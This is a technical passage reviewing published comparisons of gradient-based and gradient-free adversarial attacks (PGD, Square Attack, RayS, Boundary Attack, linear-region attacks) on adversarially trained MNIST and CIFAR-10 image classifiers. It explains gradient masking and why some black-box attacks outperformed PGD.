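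The comparison at eight levels also hides an error that PGD missed on image 7. The label-only attack found it at nine levels, while PGD found no error below eleven. Only an image-by-image comparison at a radius of nine or ten levels would reveal the difference.

### Small changes to a PGD-trained MNIST network

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, measured such distances on Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST network, which PGD training at an L-infinity radius of 0.3 had made robust. They used three norms, including L0, which counts the pixels the attacker changes, however much each one changes.

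Their gradient attacks included FGSM, DeepFool and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD. They repeated these attacks with gradients estimated from the scores, trying several step sizes for the estimate. They also ran transfer attacks, random noise, the Boundary Attack and the Pointwise Attack, a new label-only attack for the L0 norm. The Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks until the network misclassifies the image, then goes through the changed pixels and restores each one if the image stays misclassified. It stops when it can restore no more pixels.

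The table gives the median distance, then the accuracy at a fixed radius. If an attack fails at every size, its distance counts as infinite.

| Norm and radius | Attack | Undefended network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 1.5 | BIM | 1.1 / 13% | 4.8 / 88% |
| L2, 1.5 | BIM, estimated gradients | 1.1 / 37% | 3.4 / 88% |
| L2, 1.5 | DeepFool | 1.2 / 18% | 9.0 / 91% |
| L2, 1.5 | Transfer | 1.1 / 14% | 3.7 / 94% |
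| L2, 1.5 | Pointwise Attack | 3.4 / 91% | 1.9 / 71% |
| L2, 1.5 | Boundary Attack | 1.2 / 21% | 1.4 / 37% |
| L2, 1.5 | All L2 attacks | 1.1 / 8% | 1.4 / 35% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | BIM | 0.08 / 0% | 0.36 / 90% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | All L-infinity attacks | 0.08 / 0% | 0.34 / 88% |
| L0, 12 pixels | Pointwise Attack, ten runs | 9 / 19% | 4 / 0% |

Under L2 changes, the Boundary Attack lowered accuracy 51 points further than BIM did. The median adversarial distance was 1.4, close to the undefended network's 1.1 and well below the median above 5 that Mądry and colleagues had originally reported. Under L0 changes, adversarial training reduced robustness: changing four pixels was enough to misclassify half of the images, compared with nine on the undefended network.

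Two other black-box methods did no better here than the gradient attacks. Score-based gradient estimates left 88% accuracy, the same as exact gradients, and transfer left 94%. A tester who used all three kinds of attack would have seen them agree and overestimated this network's L2 robustness.

Nothing like this happened under the L-infinity norm used in training. All the attacks together reduced accuracy to 88%, compared with 90% for BIM alone.

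Schott and colleagues also encountered the problem with fixed radii. An ordinary network that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image had the same median L-infinity distance as the PGD-trained network, 0.34, but its accuracy at a radius of 0.3 was 64%, compared with 88% for the PGD-trained network. Their own classifier, which chooses a digit based on how well a model of each digit can reproduce the image, had a median of 0.44 in its rounded version but only 77% accuracy at 0.3. At 0.35, it would have beaten the PGD-trained network, which does best at 0.3 because it was trained for that radius.

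### Why the gradients were no help

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the failure to the network's first layer. Nearly all of that layer's 32 filters have tiny weights. The other three each have one large weight, so they look at one pixel at a time and compute something like

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1.34\,(x-0.3)\big),$$

where $x$ is the pixel's brightness and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two of the filters switch on at a brightness of 0.3, and the third at 0.7.

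Most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white. An attacker with an L-infinity radius of 0.3 can raise a black background pixel ($x=0$) to at most 0.3, where $z$ is still zero. The attacker can lower a white pixel only to 0.7, where the filters that were on are still on or just switching off. The filters therefore almost never flip within the L-infinity ball, so the loss is smooth and PGD optimizes it well. The loss is flat because the changes really have little effect.

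With an L2 radius of 1.5, the attacker can turn two black pixels completely white, a change with L2 norm $\sqrt 2\approx 1.41$, and $z$ jumps from zero to 0.94 at each. But the gradient at $x=0$ is zero, since raising a pixel slightly changes nothing, so it gives PGD no information about which of several hundred black pixels to raise. The flatness is the same as before, but here it hides adversarial examples from PGD.

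It also explains why estimated gradients did no better. A probe that raises a black pixel by less than 0.3 also measures a gradient of zero. The label-only attacks start above the threshold. The Boundary Attack begins with noise in which most pixels are brighter than 0.3, and the Pointwise Attack begins with white specks, so the filters are already on and the attacks only have to find which ones can be switched off.

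Some earlier work had blamed the network's small gradients instead. Tramèr and Boneh objected that small gradients would also have hampered L-infinity PGD, which appears close to optimal. They also plotted the loss in the plane spanned by PGD's change and a gradient-free attack's change to the same image. The loss surface looks like a staircase, and the gradient-free attack's successful change is at right angles to the one PGD explored.

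The network learned the thresholds during training. Mądry and colleagues tried building similar filters into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

### Two networks in the wrong order

Tramèr and Boneh repeated the comparison on networks they trained themselves, using Mądry and colleagues' MNIST design. They tested 1,000 images at an L2 radius of 2. They trained the last two networks in the table on L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks together, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For one they used the average loss over the three attacks, and for the other they used the worst attack for each image.

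| Attacks used in training | L2 PGD | Carlini and Wagner, L2 | Boundary Attack | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| L2 | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| All three norms, average | 77.7% | 72.3% | 64.6% | 58.3% |
| All three norms, worst case | 75.7% | 71.8% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

The L-infinity network is 60 points worse at resisting L2 changes than the network trained on them, although PGD alone makes it look better. On the L2-trained network, the Boundary Attack is seven points weaker than PGD, as expected, so nothing there suggests masked gradients.

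The networks in the last two rows were trained on L2 PGD, unlike Mądry and colleagues' network in the first row, which was never trained against L2 changes. The Boundary Attack still beat PGD on them by 13 and 16 points. These networks had learned thresholds to resist the L-infinity attack, and the thresholds also interfered with the L2 attack, which lowered the training loss without making the networks robust. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that training on a strong multi-step attack can produce masked gradients, which people had generally thought it avoided.

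They found it odd that the L2-trained network did not learn the same trick, because thresholds would have given it a lower training loss. The solution it learned instead was far better in practice.

None of this carried over to CIFAR-10, where pixels take the full range of brightness values and a threshold at the edge of the ball would protect very little. Tramèr and Boneh attacked an L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network with L1 changes. The network kept 52.7% accuracy under the Pointwise Attack and 19.4% under their own gradient attack. It was also fragile against L1 changes, but a gradient attack was enough to show this. On MNIST, the Square Attack, using L2 changes, also did better than gradient attacks on an L-infinity-trained network.

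### Inside the ball the network trained on

The L2 result uses perturbations of a kind that the public MNIST network was not trained against. The L-infinity radius used in training is a better test of the conjecture about PGD, and label-only attacks have a mixed record there.

On the PGD-trained MNIST network, HopSkipJump with 50,000 queries succeeded on 11.0% of correctly classified images at a radius of 0.3, and BIM, a gradient attack, succeeded on 7.4%. The network classifies 98.4% of clean images correctly, so the attacks reduced its accuracy to about 87.6% and 91.1%. HopSkipJump therefore did better than BIM, but not better than gradient attacks in general, since the public leaderboard for the same design later reached an accuracy of 88.00%. If this test used 1,000 images, as others in the paper did, sampling error alone is about one point, so 87.6% and 88.0% are indistinguishable.

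Tramèr and Boneh ran an earlier version of the same attack, then called Boundary Attack++, on their own L-infinity-trained MNIST network. The network kept 98.5% accuracy under this attack and 91.1% under PGD. The two tests of nearly the same attack probably gave such different results because of the number of queries or the settings, though the networks differed too.

Chen and Gu ran the most complete comparison on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 random test images, a radius of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image. They tested a PGD-trained network, TRADES (a variant that balances accuracy on clean and attacked images), and three newer defences with higher reported robustness. The PGD columns show results for 100-step attacks.

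| Network | No attack | HopSkipJump | RayS | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.4% | 76.8% | 54.0% | 50.6% | 51.5% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 71.6% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 55.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9% | 66.6% | 42.5% | 60.1% | 57.9% |
| Feature Scatter | 91.3% | 70.0% | 44.5% | 70.4% | 54.8% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0% | 70.5% | 46.9% | 75.3% | 68.9% |

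Both label-only attacks, HopSkipJump and RayS, did worse than PGD on the PGD-trained network. HopSkipJump succeeded on only about 12% of the images that the network had classified correctly, although it had succeeded on 99.7% against an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a quarter as many queries. RayS came within 3.4 points of PGD on the PGD-trained network and within one or two points on the TRADES-trained network.

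More queries would probably not have helped RayS much. The network's accuracy under attack and the average distance to the boundary levelled off after about 10,000 iterations, around the point where RayS has tried every block size, so it seems to have been stuck at patterns that no single flip could improve. RayS also did better than HopSkipJump on average distance, with 0.038 against 0.060. The radius of the ball was 0.031, so HopSkipJump was usually stopping well outside it. These are aggregate figures, so RayS may still have fooled the PGD-trained network on a few images where PGD had failed.

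In the bottom three rows, black-box attacks beat the better version of PGD by 10 to 22 points. Even HopSkipJump, which was weak everywhere, beat cross-entropy PGD on Adversarial Interpolation by almost five points. That alone should have made a tester suspicious, because HopSkipJump was so far behind on the PGD-trained network.

Chen and Gu attribute RayS's advantage over PGD to PGD's cross-entropy loss. Two intermediate attack images can give the correct class the same probability, and so have the same cross-entropy, even though one has a strong rival class and is much closer to being misclassified than the other, which has none. This explanation fits the result on Feature Scatter, where switching to the margin loss lowered accuracy under PGD from 70.4% to 54.8%. It explains less of the result on the other two defences, where the margin loss gained only two to six points and RayS was still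 clearly stronger.

On Feature Scatter, the white-box feature attack mentioned earlier did seven points better than RayS. So the defence's gradients were usable, and RayS had beaten a badly chosen gradient attack.

### Label-only attacks in 2026

Recent work in this line has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ADBA, previously the leading attack for L-infinity changes, as a version of RayS that compares pairs of sign patterns directly instead of locating the boundary for each one. The paper's own attack, DPAttack, changes two other parts of RayS. It replaces the all-ones starting pattern with one computed from the image's frequency content, which takes no queries. It also chooses blocks that follow the structure of that pattern, because a block that mixes pixel values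 needing opposite signs helps with some and hurts with others.

They also prove that, given enough queries, RayS-like searches approach FGSM. By their bound, picking sign patterns at random would take about 15 trillion tries on CIFAR-10 to have an even chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the true gradient. Searching by blocks avoids most of them. The theorem fits the 2020 results, since an attack that imitates a single gradient step should come close to PGD on a network with a smooth loss but should not be expected to beat it.

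Liu and colleagues tested their attack on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, especially with few queries. Because this result compares label-only attacks with each other, it is much more relevant to how few queries an outsider needs to fool a robust network than to whether PGD misses adversarial examples.

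*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that fools adversarially trained networks using only predicted labels. The attack uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to encode images as short codes and decode them again. It searches for a change to the image's code, decodes the original and changed codes, and adds the difference between the two decoded images to the original image. After 5,000 queries, the attacked images are almost identical to the originals on standard measures of visual similarity.

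But PGD training covers changes within a fixed per-pixel limit, not all changes that are hard to see. A smooth change to an edge or a patch of colour can be hard to see and still move some pixels by more than eight levels, and a network trained at 8/255 offers no protection against that. As with the L2 changes on MNIST, an attack's success with such changes reflects how narrow the training was. To show that it beats PGD, the attack would have to find errors inside the same ball, on images where PGD had found none.

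## 2019 to 2020: random search beats gradient attacks on MNIST

Label-only attacks exposed large weaknesses in PGD-trained MNIST networks, but mostly outside the threat set used in training. Within that set, an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3, they did no better than the strongest gradient attacks. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) described a score-based attack that changes one random square of the image at a time and keeps the change if it helps, without computing or estimating a gradient. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, a single run of 5,000 queries fooled 106 more of the 10,000 test images than 50 runs of PGD with 100 steps each.

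### One step of the search

The attacker tries to push the margin below zero, as in SPSA:

$$L(\hat x)=f_y(\hat x)-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(\hat x).$$

Here $f_k$ is the score of class $k$, and $y$ is the correct class. For L-infinity changes of radius $\varepsilon$, the attack runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move each colour channel up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random. A CIFAR-10 image needs 96 coin tosses, one for each of 32 columns in each of three channels.
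2. Take the current side length $h$ from a schedule and pick a random position for an $h$ by $h$ square.
3. Toss a coin for each colour channel. Set every value of that channel inside the square to the original value plus $\varepsilon$ or minus $\varepsilon$.
4. Clip values that have left the range from 0 to 1, and query the network once.
5. Keep the new image if the margin fell. Otherwise go back to the old one.
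6. Repeat from step 2 until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

The published algorithm gets the effect of step 3 by adding $2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$ to the whole square and projecting back into the ball. Adding $2\varepsilon$ moves a value at $-\varepsilon$ to $+\varepsilon$. A value already at $+\varepsilon$ overshoots to $3\varepsilon$, and the projection returns it to $+\varepsilon$.

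This method, random search, dates from 1963. It starts each trial from the best image so far, so it can build up an error from many small improvements. The random sampling that Athalye and colleagues recommended as a check draws each point independently, so it can't build on a near miss.

### Why corners, and why squares

After every step, each value is exactly $\varepsilon$ above or below its original unless clipping has changed it, so the image stays at a corner of the L-infinity ball. Both this attack and RayS search corners because successful L-infinity attacks mostly end there. If the margin were linear, its lowest point in the ball would always be a corner. On MNIST, this restriction limits a black pixel to 0 or 0.3 and a white pixel to 0.7 or 1. The attack cannot find an error that exists only in the interior of the ball.

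The case for squares comes from the way convolutional networks read images. Their first layer slides small filters across the picture, and each filter output is a weighted sum over a patch of, say, three by three pixels. To move that output as far as possible, the attacker has to change the whole patch. So a good shape for a change of fixed area is the one that contains the most complete patches. A rectangle of $a$ by $b$ pixels contains $(a-s+1)(b-s+1)$ patches of side $s$. With 36 pixels to change and three-by-three patches, the counts are:

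| Shape | Complete patches inside |
|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 16 |
| 4 by 9 | 14 |
| 3 by 12 | 10 |
| 2 by 18 | 0 |

Thirty-six pixels scattered over the image would not normally contain a full convolutional filter window. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a square or the shape closest to it always contains the most windows.

Using one sign for the whole square in each channel has a similar justification, since neighbouring pixels tend to have gradients of the same sign. If the gradient is constant over a square of side 7, changing all 49 pixels in the same direction has an effect proportional to 49, while independent random signs mostly cancel and reduce this to about 7.

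Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on an undefended ImageNet network at a radius of 0.05. Every variant fooled the network on all the images, so they compared the average number of queries:

| Shape of each change | Signs | Start | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | independent | stripes | 401 |
| Scattered pixels | one per channel | stripes | 339 |
| Square | independent | stripes | 153 |
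| Rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 |
| Square | one per channel | random | 91 |
| Square | one per channel | stripes | 73 |

On another undefended network, the median number of queries was one, so the starting stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded.

None of this explains the MNIST results very well. The ablation used an undefended network and colour photographs, and the argument about patches assumes filters that respond to a whole patch. But Tramèr and Boneh found that only a few first-layer filters in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network are active, and that each of these responds to a single pixel. Squares may still help there because of later layers, or because a digit's strokes are several pixels wide, but nobody has shown which.

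The convergence theorem doesn't settle the question either. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search eventually reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, but only for a variant that gives every value in the square its own sign, on a smooth loss with no limit on the size of the change. The real attack doesn't meet these conditions. If the gradient alternates in sign like a chessboard, it cancels over any two-by-two square, so changing all the values in that square by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged to first order. Even where the theorem applies, it only guarantees reaching a nearly flat point, and PGD stops at flat points too.

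### The schedule

The attack has one setting, $p$, the fraction of the image that the first squares cover. On an image $w$ pixels wide, the side of the square is $\sqrt{p\,w^2}$, rounded to the nearest whole number. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves $p$ after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. For other budgets, it scales these query counts in proportion.

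With $p=0.05$ on a CIFAR-10 image, the first squares have sides of 7 pixels, since $\sqrt{0.05\times 32^2}$ is 7.2. After ten queries, $p$ is 0.025 and the sides are 5 pixels. For the robust MNIST networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues used $p=0.8$, so the first squares are 25 pixels wide on an image 28 pixels wide.

| Queries so far | Side on CIFAR-10, $p=0.05$ | Side on MNIST, $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
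| 0 | 7 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 18 |
| 50 | 4 | 13 |
| 200 | 3 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 2 |

A square of side 25 fits into an MNIST image in 16 positions and can either raise or lower the pixel values, so for its first ten queries the attack chooses among 32 moves that each cover 625 of the 784 pixels. Later squares refine the pattern. This resembles a gradient attack that lowers its step size over time.

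Implementations differ slightly. The torchattacks library halves $p$ one extra time, after 500 queries, so its squares on CIFAR-10 shrink to single pixels after 1,000 queries instead of 2,000. AutoAttack uses the 10,000-query schedule without rescaling it but stops at 5,000 queries, so by the published schedule its squares on MNIST never get smaller than three by three pixels.

### A million queries per image

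Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack at the training radius of 0.3 on two MNIST networks that many people had already tried to break. They allowed 20,000 queries per run and 50 runs per image, and counted an image as broken if any run succeeded.

On the PGD-trained network, the Square Attack was slightly weaker than the best gradient attack in the comparison. It left 88.25% accuracy, while the gradient attack left 88.13%, a difference of 12 images in 10,000. That gradient attack was PGD with better starting points. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) observed that PGD's usual random starts are spread evenly over the pixels, and instead chose starts that spread out the network's class scores.

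The Square Attack, which uses no gradients, appears to have led MadryLab's white-box leaderboard for a month in early 2020. Its entry is dated 14 January, and the entry by Tashiro and colleagues that overtook it came a month later. A stronger entry, at 88.06%, is dated 29 February 2019, a day that did not exist, so the year is presumably 2020. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, ordinary PGD had already reduced accuracy to 88.21%, but it used 1.8 million gradient steps per image.

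On the network trained with TRADES, the Square Attack lowered accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best earlier white-box attack, a difference of 75 images. Later the same year, GAMA, a gradient attack by Sriramanan and colleagues, lowered accuracy to 92.57% with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, one image better than the Square Attack.

With 50 runs of 20,000 queries, random search uses a million queries on every image that survives, or roughly nine billion on the MNIST test set. GAMA got the same result with about a fifth as many passes through the network, since each of its 100,000 steps takes one forward and one backward pass. On the PGD-trained network, random search used fewer passes than PGD, which needed 1.8 million gradient steps, or 3.6 million passes, to reach 88.21%.

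Croce and Hein ran the Square Attack once, with 5,000 queries, on the same two networks. This left 88.56% accuracy on the PGD-trained network and 92.97% on the one trained with TRADES. Using a million queries instead broke only 31 and 39 more images, respectively. The result also varies little with the random seed. In ten runs on 1,000 images, accuracy on the PGD-trained network was 87.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, or one image. The successful attacks needed a median of 52 queries.

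PGD depends far more on luck than random search does. On MadryLab's leaderboard, 50 runs of PGD fooled the network on nearly 300 more images than one run. Those 50 runs used 5,000 gradients and left the network with 89.62% accuracy. One run of random search lowered accuracy further, to 88.56%, with 5,000 queries, each of which takes less computation than a gradient.

Other score-based attacks were much weaker. SignHunter, which searches for the signs of the gradient block by block, left the PGD-trained network with 91.47% accuracy.

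### Nine MNIST networks

Two networks are a small sample, but Croce and Hein's AutoAttack study covered nine MNIST networks at the same radius. The table gives the accuracy under APGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss and five restarts. It then gives the lowest accuracy under any one of AutoAttack's three gradient attacks, the accuracy under one run of the Square Attack, and the accuracy under all four AutoAttack components together.

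| How the network was trained | APGD, five restarts | Best of the three gradient attacks | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a provable guarantee (2020) | 94.58% | 94.88% | 93.97% | 93.96% |
| With interval bound propagation | 93.81% | 93.93% | 92.88% | 92.83% |
| TRADES | 93.14% | 93.58% | 92.97% | 92.81% |
| Margin maximization | 93.51% | 94.58% | 91.42% | 91.40% |
| Control of level sets | 98.79% | 94.16% | 90.86% | 90.85% |
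| PGD | 89.40% | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Attacks from a trained generator | 92.45% | 93.56% | 88.00% | 87.99% |
| One-step, random start | 84.74% | 86.34% | 83.07% | 82.93% |
| Kernelized mapping | 23.83% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the networks and tied at zero accuracy on the ninth. Croce and Hein's "9/9 on MNIST" counts the networks on which it pushed accuracy below what the defence's designers had reported, which is easier than being the strongest attack. People often misquote the figure as nine wins out of nine.

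The last two columns show how the attacks overlap. On the PGD-trained network, the Square Attack broke 997 images that the network had classified correctly, and all four attacks together broke 1,003. The three gradient attacks therefore found at most six errors that the Square Attack missed, while the Square Attack broke at least 201 images that the best single gradient attack did not. Across all nine networks, the gradient attacks broke between 0 and 16 images per network that the Square Attack had missed.

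How fair is the comparison? Five restarts of APGD amount to about 1,000 passes through the network, and the Square Attack had up to 5,000. AutoAttack's three gradient attacks take 1,900 steps per surviving image between them, which is closer to an equal budget. The choice of gradient attack matters as much as the budget. On the PGD-trained network with the cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and five restarts, Croce and Hein measured these accuracies:

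| Gradient attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD, steps of 0.03 | 90.75% |
| PGD, steps of 0.075 | 90.88% |
| PGD, steps of 0.6 | 91.97% |
| PGD with momentum, steps of 0.075 | 90.29% |
| APGD | 89.40% |

The best and worst of these differ by 2.6 points, three times the gap between APGD and the Square Attack. Comparing random search with PGD at a bad step size would have shown a much larger win for random search.

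In the row for steps of 0.6, every step carries a pixel to the edge of its range, so PGD jumps from corner to corner. Croce and Hein found that such jumps work best against defences that spoil their gradients, where PGD becomes an informed random search. On the PGD-trained MNIST network they work worst, which suggests that the gradients there are informative and that PGD fails for another reason. The long gradient runs on the leaderboard support this. Gradient attacks can reach almost every error the Square Attack finds on this network, but for a few hundred images only a small share of starting points lead there. A method that doesn't have to go uphill from its starting point finds those errors with much less computation.

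Gradient attacks did worse on some other networks in the table. On the one trained with attacks from a generator, five restarts of APGD left accuracy above 92% with each of the three losses Croce and Hein tried, while the Square Attack cut it to 88.00%. They didn't run thousands of restarts on that network, so a careful gradient attack might have closed that gap too. On the network with controlled level sets, attacks using the cross-entropy loss hardly worked, but APGD with a margin loss cut accuracy to about 93%, against 90.86% for the Square Attack. The poor choice of loss therefore explains most of the Square Attack's eight-point lead over the cross-entropy attacks.

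The first network in the table is proven to classify at least 93.32% of the test images correctly under every allowed change, so its true robust accuracy lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. At most 506 correctly classified images have adversarial examples. The Square Attack found them for 441 of these images and APGD with five restarts for 380. The designers' own attack had found them for only 200, leaving an accuracy of 96.38%. Exact verification could determine whether the remaining 64 images have adversarial examples, but it is feasible only for networks about this small.

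### Outside the training ball

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried an L2 version of the Square Attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network, where L2 PGD was already known to fail. An L2 budget covers the whole image, so once it is used up, changing one pixel more means changing others less. Each step picks two random windows, erases the change in one and uses the freed budget in the other. The new change has two sharp peaks, one positive and one negative. In a window nine pixels wide, the height of a peak falls from 1.46 at its centre to 0.46 one pixel away and 0.04 at the edge. These are the heights before the attack rescales the pattern to fit the budget.

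The next table compares one run of this attack with PGD and with three other score-based attacks, each limited to 10,000 queries.

| Attack | L2 radius 2.0 | L2 radius 2.5 | L2 radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 runs | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 runs | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
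| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a radius of 2.0, the network's accuracy was 43 points lower under the Square Attack than under PGD with 100 restarts. The other three black-box attacks were all weaker than a single run of PGD. A tester who used any of them to check PGD's result would have found no problem and overestimated the network's robust accuracy by 60 points.

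SignHunter and Bandits fail for different reasons. SignHunter moves every pixel by the same amount, which is $2/\sqrt{784}$, or 0.07, at an L2 radius of 2 and 0.11 at a radius of 3. The network's first layer removes changes smaller than 0.3 to black pixels, so SignHunter never crosses that threshold. Bandits, the attack from Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry's *Prior Convictions*, estimates gradients from scores, so it does poorly on a flat loss for much the same reason PGD does. At the larger radii, Bandits does about as well as PGD with 100 restarts.

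SimBA changes one pixel by 0.5 at a time, which is a large enough step to get off a flat part of the loss. But it tries each pixel only once and never undoes a change. Sixteen accepted steps use up a radius of 2, and the attack cannot recover the part of that budget used on poor early choices. The Square Attack makes large changes that it can later revise. Avoiding gradients is therefore not enough to escape a flat loss, because whether an attack detects any change in the loss depends on the shape of the changes it tries.

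### Solving the network one region at a time

The strongest L2 result on this network came from an attack that has full access to the weights but does not use gradient ascent on the loss. The attack, from *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019), relies on most image networks being built from ReLU units, which output either zero or a linear function of their input. The space of images therefore divides into a huge number of regions with flat sides. Inside each region no unit switches on or off, so every class score is a linear function of the pixels.

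Within one region, the smallest L2 change that reaches another class is the solution of a quadratic program, a type of problem with a single best answer that standard methods find reliably. Solving it in every region would give the true minimum for the image, but there are far too many regions. So the attack samples them:

1. For each of the few likeliest wrong classes, find the closest training image that the network assigns to that class. Search along the line from it to the original for the nearest point the network still gets wrong.
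2. Sample a point near the best adversarial image so far, favouring the side that faces the original.
3. Look up which units are on at that point, which identifies its region. Skip the region if the attack has already solved it.
4. Solve the quadratic program in the region. If the answer is closer to the original than the current best, keep it.
5. Repeat for 500 regions from each starting image.

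An invented one-pixel example shows why the linear-region attack gets past a threshold. Suppose the margin is $0.5-1.34\max(0,\,x-0.3)$ and the pixel starts at black, $x=0$. The gradient there is zero, so PGD does not move. The linear-region attack starts from a misclassified point such as $x=1$, in the region above 0.3, where the margin is the line $0.5-1.34(x-0.3)$. This line crosses zero at $x=0.67$, so one solve gives the smallest change that works, however flat the loss is at the start.

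This attack is only loosely "gradient-free". It doesn't follow the gradient of the loss from the original image, but the linear function in each region is given by the network's gradient at any point inside it, and the solver uses gradient descent on the quadratic program. The attack also needs the network's weights, so its wins over PGD are wins by another white-box attack.

Croce and colleagues compared it with 40-step PGD and Carlini and Wagner's 100,000-step attack on MadryLab's PGD-trained MNIST network, using the first 500 test images.

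| L2 radius | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10,000 runs | Carlini and Wagner | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |

At a radius of 2.0, ten thousand restarts used 400,000 gradients per image and still gave an estimate of robust accuracy that was 50 points too high. The Square Attack gave a much better estimate, 16.7%, with 10,000 queries, though on a different set of images. The linear-region attack, which uses the structure of the network, did better still. At a radius of 1.5, it reduced accuracy to 25.8%, compared with 35% for the eleven attacks that Schott and colleagues ran together. By this measure, the network was only slightly more robust to L2 changes than an undefended one.

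The linear-region attack lost most or all of its advantage when the network had been trained for robustness in the same norm used in the test. On an MNIST network that Croce and colleagues trained with L2 PGD, ordinary PGD with 10,000 restarts was the stronger attack. It reduced accuracy to 67.2% at an L2 radius of 2.0 and 36.6% at 2.5, compared with 68.0% and 41.6% for the linear-region attack. In networks trained for provable guarantees, the advantage was smaller with matching norms but did not disappear. At an L2 radius of 2.0, a network trained for L-infinity robustness kept 27.0% accuracy under PGD with 10,000 restarts and only 4.8% under the linear-region attack. A network trained by the same method for L2 robustness kept 27.0% and 23.8%.

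The gains were smaller on the other datasets. For German traffic signs, the linear-region attack's largest gain over the best rival attack was 4.2 points, again on an L-infinity-trained network under L2 changes. On smaller CIFAR-10 networks, it stayed within 1.4 points of the best attack, and Carlini and Wagner's attack was slightly better on average. The linear-region attack was also slow. It took 150 hours on one GPU to process 500 images, or 18 minutes per image, while PGD with 10,000 restarts took 18 hours for each radius.

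Croce and colleagues also attacked the large PGD-trained network from the CIFAR-10 challenge, which has nearly 2.9 million units, after replacing its image normalization with a linear version. They could test only 100 images. At an L2 radius of 0.5, PGD with 1,000 restarts left 53% accuracy and the linear-region attack left 54%. At a radius of 1.25, PGD left 15% and the linear-region attack left 12%. The linear-region attack solved thousands of regions exactly but found at most three more errors than PGD in the 100 images.

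## 2020 onward: what a gradient-free attack adds once gradient attacks are run well

On the PGD-trained MNIST network, gradient attacks eventually found nearly every error that random search had found, but with far more computation. A black-box attack can therefore win because the target's gradients are useless, or because they are useful but the tester ran the gradient attack with a bad step size, too few restarts, or a loss that goes flat when the network is confident. The two attacks' success rates alone don't show which cause applies. Since 2020, testers have had a standard set of gradient attacks that avoids the most common of these mistakes, so they can measure what random search still adds.

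### The logit pairing defences

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried to make networks robust by controlling their logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing trains the network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. Clean logit pairing does the same for pairs of ordinary images, which avoids having to make adversarial examples, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. On ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, cut the accuracy of a network trained this way to 0.6% with a gradient attack that pushed each image towards a chosen wrong class.

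In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) studied the two defences that take less compute. They trained their own networks because Kannan and colleagues had not released theirs, and attacked 1,000 MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3. Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran three score-based attacks on the same two networks, and the last three rows of the table show those results.

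| Attack | Clean logit pairing | Logit squeezing | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps of 0.01, one run | 62.4% | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| SPSA | 44.8% | 54.1% | 92.9% |
| PGD, 200 steps of 0.2, one run | 29.1% | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| PGD, 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 restarts | 4.1% | 5.0% | 88.0% |
| SignHunter | 62.1% | 65.7% | |
| Bandits | 33.3% | 37.3% | |
| Square Attack, one run | 6.1% | 2.6% | |

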